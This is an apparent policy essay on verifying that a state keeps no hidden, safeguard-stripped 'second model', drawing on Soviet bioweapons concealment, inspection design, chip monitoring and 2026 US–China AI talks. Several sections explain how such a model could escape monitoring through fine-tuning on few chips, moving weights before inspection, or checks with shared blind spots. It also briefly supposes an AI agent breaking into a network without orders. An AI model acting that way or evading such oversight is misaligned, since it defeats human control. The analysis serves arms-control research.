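The secret came out through Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas gives March. Pasechnik described the network, its purpose and its attempts to engineer new germs. Western officials were cautious about his account at first, according to Wright's (2001) Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*.

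Hoffman's article uses internal Soviet papers to show how the government responded. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that any exchange would contradict everything the country had said before, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea within a day. On 14 May the British and American ambassadors formally protested. The next day a senior official sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a history of the programme so selective that Hoffman considers it a lie to the president. In August the foreign minister told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

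The head of A's government might be in Gorbachev's position. If a cyber unit had kept a second model without telling its superiors, he could sincerely assure B that there was none.

### What the visitors saw

After long negotiations, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They did not visit the army's own biological institutes. The institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, was officially meant to prevent and treat diseases such as anthrax. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* reports that the visitors found a chamber there for spreading germs through the air and a reinforced room for testing explosives, neither of which fitted that purpose. According to later accounts, a staff member at the Vector institute in Siberia told a British inspector that colleagues were working with smallpox, and the managers then denied it.

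The experts left more suspicious than when they arrived, but the Soviet Union continued to deny everything. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited American sites in return. One member was Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later wrote the memoir *Biohazard*. He has said the trip convinced him that the Americans really had ended their biological weapons programme. He left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

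By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that it had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention. He ordered the programme closed. According to Zilinskas, the defence ministry undermined him by keeping its biological institutes running and their work secret.

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement that began the trilateral process. Russia said it had stopped offensive research and promised to halve the staff of its military biological projects. It also agreed to unlimited access at any time to non-military sites (Los Angeles Times, 1992), but for military sites it agreed only to working groups that would consider inspections. A minister told the House of Commons that British and American experts had visited five sites in Russia by April 1994, all non-military (Hansard, 1994). Russia never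 opened its military institutes to inspection, the process gradually ended, and after Vladimir Putin came to power Russia again said that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

The table shows what each piece of evidence contributed.

| Evidence | What outsiders learned | What Moscow could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk outbreak, 1979 | Something was wrong near one military site | Blame tainted meat |
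| Pasechnik, 1989 | The purpose and scale of the whole network | Call it one man's story |
| Visits, January 1991 | Equipment that did not fit the civilian purpose | Deny it, and keep military sites off the list |
| Yeltsin's admission, 1992 | Official confirmation | Withdraw it, as Putin's government did |
| Alibek, 1992 | A second inside account | Deny it |
| Visits, 1992 to 1994 | The state of five non-military sites | Keep the military institutes closed |

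Pasechnik revealed the programme to the West. The inspections supported his account with physical evidence and made the denials harder to believe, and the pressure for access forced senior officials to deal with the subject. But the visitors knew which institutes mattered largely because he had told them, and without him they might have left Obolensk having seen only a presentation about vaccines.

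### Why the buildings gave so little away

Legitimate anthrax research uses much of the same equipment as illegitimate research, which made the Obolensk institute's official purpose hard to check. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two properties to explain why states manage to limit some technologies that have both civilian and military uses but not others.

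Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the two uses need different designs and factories, whether armed forces deploy it differently, and how fast a state could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. An inspector who examines a widely used technology will learn about much more than the treaty covers.

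| | Few uses | Used everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the easiest to limit | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or on restricted visits |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since the 1950s, drones, cyber weapons: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases where inspectors need to see a great deal but the host can safely show very little. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

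They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone as well, because the signs of a system's military purpose would be buried in its code and the same methods would be in use all over the economy. They suggest that states might do better to regulate how others use such technology than whether they have it, though a state could then respond only after the damage was done. This would not help B, which already has a promise about use and could not respond to a breach.

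The theory describes tendencies, and a technology can move from one cell to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads. The Americans could tell them apart from above, so they dropped their demand for inspections.

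### Access that reassures one side and exposes the other

An honest state may also refuse inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that any arms agreement must give the monitoring state a good enough chance of catching a cheat, without revealing so much that the monitoring state gains a military advantage worth breaking the agreement for. Some weapons cannot be monitored in a way that meets both conditions.

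Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement is worth 10 to A and that a second model would be worth another 3. If B caught A, A would lose the agreement but still have the model, because it is only a file. Cheating then pays if

3 > 10 × chance of being caught

or in other words if the chance is below 30%. B therefore needs inspections that would find a second model at least 30% of the time. If such inspections also exposed military secrets worth 12, A would turn them down even if it had nothing to hide. If a less revealing method brought the exposure down to 6, both states could sign.

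Coe and Vaynman's full model also includes the cost of a secret weapons programme and the chance that it fails, both of which discourage cheating. Both are close to zero for a fine-tuned copy. Coe and Vaynman assume that the other side notices as soon as the programme succeeds, but B would not notice a new file on A's servers.

Their main modern example is Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was still hiding weapons. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Similarly, if A kept B out of a base, B could not tell whether A was hiding a second model or only its air defences.

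B is weaker than the states in most of these examples, so A should be less worried. A country without frontier AI could do little with the layout of a training cluster. But B could pass the layout to A's main rival, or the rival could steal it from B, so A would have to worry about every country that B's inspectors might talk to.

### Between missiles and fermenters

The War on the Rocks essay of 2026 applies both theories to AI computing. It begins with the test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet leader offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The gap reflected how much doubt each government could accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides eventually banned all nuclear tests except those underground, which were the ones that needed inspections.

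The essay then imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare any AI training run above a certain size. It places computing clusters between missiles and fermenters. Missiles sit in fixed silos that satellites can see. Fermenters, the tanks in which factories grow microbes, can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation like a missile base, but like a fermenter it may have several uses, serving a company's products, a laboratory's research and an intelligence agency.

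Inspectors who checked a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings house secret work. According to the essay, this problem grows as AI improves. Better analysis helps inspectors spot a violation, but it also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking records, including records they collected years earlier. A state that foresees this will reveal less, leaving the other state with more doubt.

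The proposed answer is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring equipment should separate the fact the treaty concerns from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what information left the building. The essay acknowledges that whether this would work against a hostile state is still conjecture. Its treaty covers only large training runs, where the doubt is smaller than for B's problem.

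### An inspection of a military data centre

Nobody has yet inspected a military data centre for a forbidden model. An inspection for B might go like this:

1. Long before any visit, A's machines record a fingerprint of whatever weights are in their memory at random moments and send it to B.
2. B picks one hall from a plan of the site and gives 12 hours' notice. From then on A may not restart or rewire any machine in that hall.
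3. Two inspectors from B enter with a technician from a neutral country and A's escorts. They bring no phones and no tools of their own. The tools come from a stock that both states built, and A may take apart a random half of it first.
4. They count the chips, check the serial numbers against A's declaration, and follow the cables to see that nothing leads out of the hall that is not on the plan.
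5. They plug an agreed device into servers of their choice. It compares the weights in memory with the list of permitted models and shows a green or a red light.
6. They leave with a form, signed by both sides, that lists the serial numbers and the lights. Photographs, logs and weights stay behind. Any disputed record goes into a safe on the site with a seal from each state.

Step 1 is necessary because A could erase a second model within minutes of hearing that inspectors were coming. Even with Step 1, A could keep the model on a machine that sends no fingerprints and move it out of the chosen hall before the inspectors arrived.

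The device in step 5 has precedents. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. American, Russian and IAEA experts later worked on ways to check plutonium from weapons without revealing its classified properties. In 2009, scientists demonstrated a prototype that measured the metal behind an "information barrier", which revealed only the verdict.

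Fujimoto and Benz point out that these devices measured physical quantities that experts on both sides could check, and that AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful system in advance. A fingerprint is also an objective measurement, but it identifies a file without showing what the file can do. The table gives judgements about which of its questions B could answer using a device.

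| B's question | Could a device answer yes or no? | What A would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Are these chips the ones A declared? | Yes | How many chips the site has, and of what type |
| Are the weights in this server on the permitted list? | Yes, if both states trust the device | Almost nothing beyond the answer |
| Has A altered its job records since it sent their fingerprint? | Yes | Nothing, if the records stay inside |
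| Does this unlisted model refuse to attack B's grid? | Partly: it could put B's test requests to the model and report a score | Something about the model's abilities |
| What does A use this unlisted model for? | No, somebody would have to explain | Perhaps a secret mission |
| Does A have another copy elsewhere? | No | — |

A red light would often have an innocent cause, such as the server running a new weather model that A had forgotten to list. A would then have to either explain its military work or look guilty.

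A's commanders would also worry about risks that no device can filter out. An inspector who walks through the building sees how it is cooled and where the power comes in, which a saboteur needs to know. He might recruit one of the staff he meets. If he returns every month, he will notice when the number of chips doubles. A would also fear that the agreed device carried malicious software, so it might insist on destroying every device after use.

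### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has rules for visits of this kind, partly because chemical companies lobbied to protect their trade secrets. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The host cannot simply refuse, but it may manage access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, make inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random, and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. If it keeps something hidden, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is unrelated to chemical weapons.

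Two of these rules would cause problems for B. The host is allowed to log off its computers, which B would want to examine. It can also keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site during that time, which could reveal the removal of tanks of nerve agent, but A could send its weights out by cable in about 15 minutes. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a state with something to hide.

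Random selection also works less well for software. Suppose a base has 50 halls, a second model runs in one of them and B may choose ten. B has a 20% chance of choosing the right hall. If the model stayed where it was, five such visits would raise the chance of finding it to

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

But A could move the model after hearing which halls B had chosen, and B's chance of catching A would then drop to nearly zero unless the fingerprints from step 1 exposed A.

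### Insiders

An insider could tell B which hall to choose, or that the model is on another base. Managed access helps B only at places that it can name. Pasechnik revealed a network that the West could not have listed, but he had to abandon his country to do it. A treaty could make such disclosures easier by giving A's engineers a legal right to report a second model to an international office, protection from prosecution, and a home abroad for their families if they needed one. A would have to post a notice telling its staff about this right, and B could ask to see it.

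The law's weakness is that A would write and enforce it. Staff might suspect that the reporting office was a trap set by A's security service, and military secrecy rules would probably override any protection in practice. The office would also receive false reports from people with grudges or from A's enemies. It could check a report by sending inspectors to the room named in the report, which would be much less intrusive than searching the whole base.

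A fine-tuned copy also needs very few people. Biopreparat had several thousand staff and operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. If it had 5,000, that is one defector in about 75,000 person-years. At the same rate, a team of ten keeping a second model for five years would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of producing a defector. This is a rough estimate from a single case, and the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave. But even if A's engineers were a hundred times as likely to talk, the chance would still be under 7%.

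If A wanted to cheat, it could also easily select a team that small for loyalty. But each member would know the whole secret, while Soviet scientists usually knew only their own part of it. Insiders may also be more willing to speak up if they believe the other side is complying. Soviet scientists had less reason to do so while they thought the Americans were doing the same work, and Alibek's visit removed that excuse. B might similarly benefit from inviting A's engineers to see for themselves that B has kept the agreement.

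### Are data centres easier to find than fermenters?

The Soviet case may make B's position look worse than it is, because a separate full training run would be much harder to hide than Biopreparat was. A biological weapons laboratory can fit inside a vaccine plant, and fermenters, unlike chips, cannot report on the work they do.

However, the Soviet Union did not need to hide its institutes. Westerners could have found Obolensk on a map, but they had no way to tell what its staff did there. B would have the same difficulty if A openly declared a data centre as belonging to a military hospital or a weather service, because a second model running on two servers there would draw no more power than the permitted models around it.

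A and B could try to make the difference visible, as happened by accident with Soviet rockets. A could put all its military AI in a few buildings used for nothing else, with chips that it buys and registers separately. Inspectors could then visit A's civilian data centres without learning much about its armed forces, and any military work they found there would be a violation in itself. B would still need access to the few military buildings, where A would be least willing to allow it. Russia's military institutes stayed closed even after the president had admitted what they had been doing.

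## The six-layer verification proposal and the US–China talks

Declarations, compute accounts, attestation and inspections each have gaps that could let A keep a second model, so B would want to use several at once. Baker and colleagues worked out how rival states could combine such methods without seeing each other's models, data or code. They drew on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts.

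### Three tasks and six layers

Under the plan, B would have the three tasks described earlier: checking A's declared uses of computing power, accounting for everything A's known data centres do, and ruling out hidden ones. The first includes confirming that models and their outputs were produced as A claims and that any test results are genuine. The third includes searching for scattered collections of chips large enough to be used to break the rules.

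The proposal has six layers of verification for these tasks, three that use hardware and three that rely on people. A full version of any one layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the regime survives if another layer fails.

| Layer | How it works | What it still needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Openly published designs that chip makers adopt, and a way to check finished chips against them | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
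| Network taps | Devices that both states have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Suitable taps, and small computing clusters that both states can guard | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Better estimates of how much power each kind of work takes, and tamper-proof server cases | Code and data written to fool the checks |
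| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Little preparation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little preparation | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Agencies that can do the work | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

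Baker and colleagues expect that A could probably get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. One open problem is how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, so that B can rule out a back door added in the factory. However, they found a plausible way to deal with every obstacle they identified. They want governments and companies to test these ideas by running pilot projects and letting skilled attackers try to defeat the equipment.

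The six-layer proposal also uses an idea from nuclear non-proliferation, that refusing to cooperate is itself a violation. If state A shut state B's inspectors out of a base, B could act without proving that the base held a second model. But A would also be in breach if it had closed the base only to protect military secrets.

A device that monitors A's chips might also be able to switch them off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A's generals might still refuse to install the device in a military data centre.

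### What falls below the plan's scale

As noted earlier, the plan covers only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. Baker and colleagues set this limit so that inspectors would leave smaller users alone. If 5,000 H100 chips worked for three months at 35% utilisation, they would perform:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The fine-tuning job in the section on training compute needed 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is more than 20,000 times less.

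The next table gives judgements about how well each layer would expose a second model, depending on how A obtained it. The hardware rows assume that the equipment works as intended and covers every registered chip, including those at small and military sites. That coverage goes well beyond what Baker and colleagues propose.

| Layer | Separate full training run | Fine-tuned copy | Same weights, changed safeguards | Model from elsewhere |
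|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Strong | Strong | Only if the chips also report filters and system prompts | Strong |
| Network taps | Strong | Good, if B re-runs a large sample of outputs | Partial, if the record includes system prompts | Good, if B re-runs a large sample of outputs |
| Analog sensors | Good, if B also re-runs declared work | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower programmes | Good, because many people know | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
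| Interviews | Good | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| National intelligence | Good | Weak | Very weak | Weak, but better if A stole the model |

Like attestation, the hardware layers do not cover chips missing from the register, so detecting B at a hidden site would depend mainly on the three personnel layers. These are weak against small teams, and a fine-tuned copy needs only a small team.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish whether a state follows a rule from whether the rule achieves its purpose. Even if B verified perfectly that A obeyed a treaty limiting the size of training runs, A could still attack B with a model trained before the treaty and fine-tuned afterwards.

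### The Oxford study's verdict on data centres and weapons

Small sites get more attention from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led by researchers at the University of Oxford. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers will be able to spread large training runs over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
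2. Better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of compute far more powerful.
3. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. Treaties may have to govern even that secret work in detail.

The last two describe B's position closely. Even so, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules about computing in data centres, including which models run there, after about five years of serious effort, though not today. One scheme would need special monitoring devices in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results confidentially.

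They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile weapons, where they rate the prospects for verification as very limited today and still limited after five years, partly because states are secretive about their weapons. A drone carries its chips with it, and its crew could load new software the day after an inspection. So B might one day be able to verify that A's data centres run no model that would hack B's grid, but not that A's drones would refuse to bomb a substation.

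Harack and colleagues list among the main difficulties of verification that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A state can prove that it has a restricted model by presenting it. To prove that it has no second model, it has to account for everything else it owns, because any gap could hide one.

It also matters who chooses the gap. Suppose that B thinks there is a 30% chance that A runs a second model in one of the 50 halls on a base, that A opens 49 of them, and that B finds nothing. If B picked the closed hall at random, the chance falls to:

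(0.30 ÷ 50) / (0.30 ÷ 50 + 0.70) ≈ 0.8%

If A picked the hall that B did not search, a cheating A would have picked the one with the second model. So B's estimate stays at 30%, even though B has searched 98% of the base.

### A limit of sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Cankaya also work, proposes much lower limits. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until researchers know how to make it safe.

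Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 such chips cost about $500,000.

The two kinds of limit work together. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about three weeks to perform 10²² FLOP and more than five and a half years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone secretly breaking the training limits would therefore need either a much larger site or a long time.

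A could still make and run a fine-tuned copy without breaking either limit. The fine-tuning would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only 6% of the size that requires approval, and 16 chips could do it in about 30 hours if A used a method that fitted in their memory. The same chips could then run 32 agents with the copy, as in the earlier example.

The treaty would also help B by slowing the improvement of any second model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer might need a couple of years. They therefore want almost every country to join. A could keep the models it already had and download existing open ones, but it would have trouble getting much better ones from an ally. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political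 will for such a treaty.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Scher and colleagues propose searching for unregistered chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, public information, electricity data, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. There is no reliable estimate of how often such a search would succeed. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence would be, and its effectiveness would vary with the country and the size of the site.

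The physical signs are easier to estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of server and cooling power, and nearly all of it turns into heat. The table assumes that A diverts chips in lots of at most 100 and that each lot has a 5% chance of exposure, an invented figure, for example through a shipping record or an informer. The times assume 35% utilisation and the training runs used earlier.

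| Hidden H100 chips | Power and heat | Chance that someone notices the missing chips | Time for a separate full training run | Time to fine-tune a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Almost 100% | 5.5 months | Under a minute |
| 5,000 | 7 megawatts | 92% | 9 years | 6 minutes |
| 2,000 | 2.8 megawatts | 64% | 23 years | 14 minutes |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5% | 2,800 years | 30 hours |

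A site that draws 140 megawatts needs the output of a small power station, so satellites or grid data would probably reveal it. A state could hide a 7-megawatt site inside a large factory. A heat camera would probably not detect a site drawing 22 kilowatts, the output of one ordinary public electric-car charger.

If A wanted to train a model from scratch, a smaller site would not necessarily be safer. Suppose that B's allies had a 20% chance each year of finding the site with 5,000 chips. Over the nine years of the run, their chance would be:

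1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87%

Better algorithms would shorten the run and reduce this figure. A fine-tuned copy would be ready on the first day, before the allies had started looking.

Chip smuggling is already a concern because the United States restricts chip exports. In November 2026 it tightened its rules on advanced chips again, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could check how a buyer uses exported chips, they could sell to some countries that they now exclude. A buyer would then have a reason to accept checks. This incentive would not work on an A that makes its own chips.

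### Why the checks have to fail for different reasons

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if each could find what the others miss. If each of two independent checks finds a second model 60% of the time, both miss it in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. With no false alarms, this is how they bring B's estimate down from 30% to the 6% mentioned earlier:

(0.30 × 0.16) / (0.30 × 0.16 + 0.70) ≈ 6%

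Now suppose that 30% of cheating states hide the second model where no check can detect it, for example on chips missing from the register. Each check still succeeds 60% of the time overall, because it detects six out of seven of the remaining second models.

| Checks that find nothing | B's estimate if the checks are independent | B's estimate if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
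| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 11% |

If the checks share a blind spot, B learns almost nothing after the second check. A cheating state would also look for the blind spot, so 30% may be too low.

Some of the six layers would fail together, although Baker and colleagues describe them as largely independent. A broken network tap and a lying witness would be unrelated failures, but all three hardware layers fail on unregistered chips, and a small, loyal team would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. B could probably expect two or three separate chances of finding a second model instead of six. Improving the chip register would help more than adding a fourth kind of sensor.

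Each check might succeed only 10% of the time against a fine-tuned copy. B would then need about 17 independent checks to learn as much as from two checks that succeed 60% of the time.

False alarms also add up. If six independent checks each had a 10% false-alarm rate, 47% of honest states would set off at least one alarm. B could decide to act only when two checks both raised an alarm. With two checks that each detected 60% of cheats, this rule would reduce false accusations to 1% of honest states, but B would catch only 36% of cheats.

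### Who would check for B

B has no frontier laboratory, and it may have no satellites or foreign spies either. Someone else would have to do much of the checking, and B would have to decide how much to trust the results.

One candidate is A's main rival, which has the means and a strong motive to find a violation, but also a motive to invent one. If the rival has a second model of its own, the two powers might agree to keep quiet about each other's. An ally of B would be less likely to make false accusations, but it might have weaker intelligence and be reluctant to offend A. B's closest ally might also be A itself.

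A shared secretariat, like the IAEA's, would be more neutral. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because members of a common institution usually get enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they contributed. Several countries in B's position could fund a secretariat together. But it would have no spies of its own and would depend on what governments chose to tell it. North Korea objected when the IAEA used another country's intelligence there.

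The table uses invented figures to show how the choice affects what B learns. B's estimate starts at 30%.

| Who checks | Reports a second model when there is one | Reports one when there is none | B's estimate after a report | B's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's rival | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% |
| B's ally | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| Shared secretariat | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

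B should take an accusation from the secretariat more seriously than one from the rival, but it learns more when the rival makes no accusation than when the secretariat makes none. Using all three would be best, provided they did not all rely on the same intelligence.

Neither of the published proposals for such an institution suits B particularly well. Scher and colleagues would have an executive council run their agreement. Its first two members would be the United States and China, each of which would also verify independently. If A were one of them, it would help decide what happened to B's complaints.

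*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an alternative, an international agency that certifies national AI regulation. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This threat would be serious for a country that depends on imported chips, but not for one that makes its own. Another weakness is that the agency would be judging A's regulator, which might have no authority over A's armed forces.

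### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China would have to agree to most of these schemes, and they began talking about AI in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the May summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi. It warns that rivalry over chips and military AI leaves the talks vulnerable to worries about access and verification.

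China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

After a summit in Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The quoted passages contain no limits, declarations or inspections.

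*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The AI talks remain with trade and finance officials, whose usual responsibilities would not cover a military's second model.

The incident channel could still be useful if one of A's agents broke into a rival's network without orders, because A could tell the rival so before it retaliated. But B would not be on the channel, and the rival would have only A's word that nobody had ordered the break-in.

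### The November understanding on human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

China's account was more general. Its state news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary did not mention limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would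 have to approve each strike. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

Even if both governments kept to it, the understanding would not protect B from a second model. An officer who ordered an unrestricted model to break into B's grid would satisfy the requirement for human involvement. The rule guards against a machine starting an attack by itself, but B mainly fears that a government will order a machine to carry one out. Planting a dormant program also might not count as a "major" operation.

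The rule would also be harder to verify than a ban on unlisted models. A hardware device can in principle identify the weights on a server, but it can't detect whether an officer considered an order or simply clicked to approve it. The understanding follows a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends building on that agreement with an official dialogue about military AI more broadly.

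Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They examine how the two countries could turn general aims for AI into specific claims that each could check, and discuss three kinds of method, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The methods differ in maturity, and the researchers want both sides to trust the research that develops them. They say practical arrangements will need more testing and discussions with governments and industry.

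Bessent's plans for the dialogue were more modest. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help both countries test the models they show each other. The United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round of talks for 27 November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

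The administration is moving faster on domestic audits. On 3 December the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announcement does not give these auditors, who will work for the companies, access to the Pentagon's networks, where Anthropic cannot see how the military uses the company's model.
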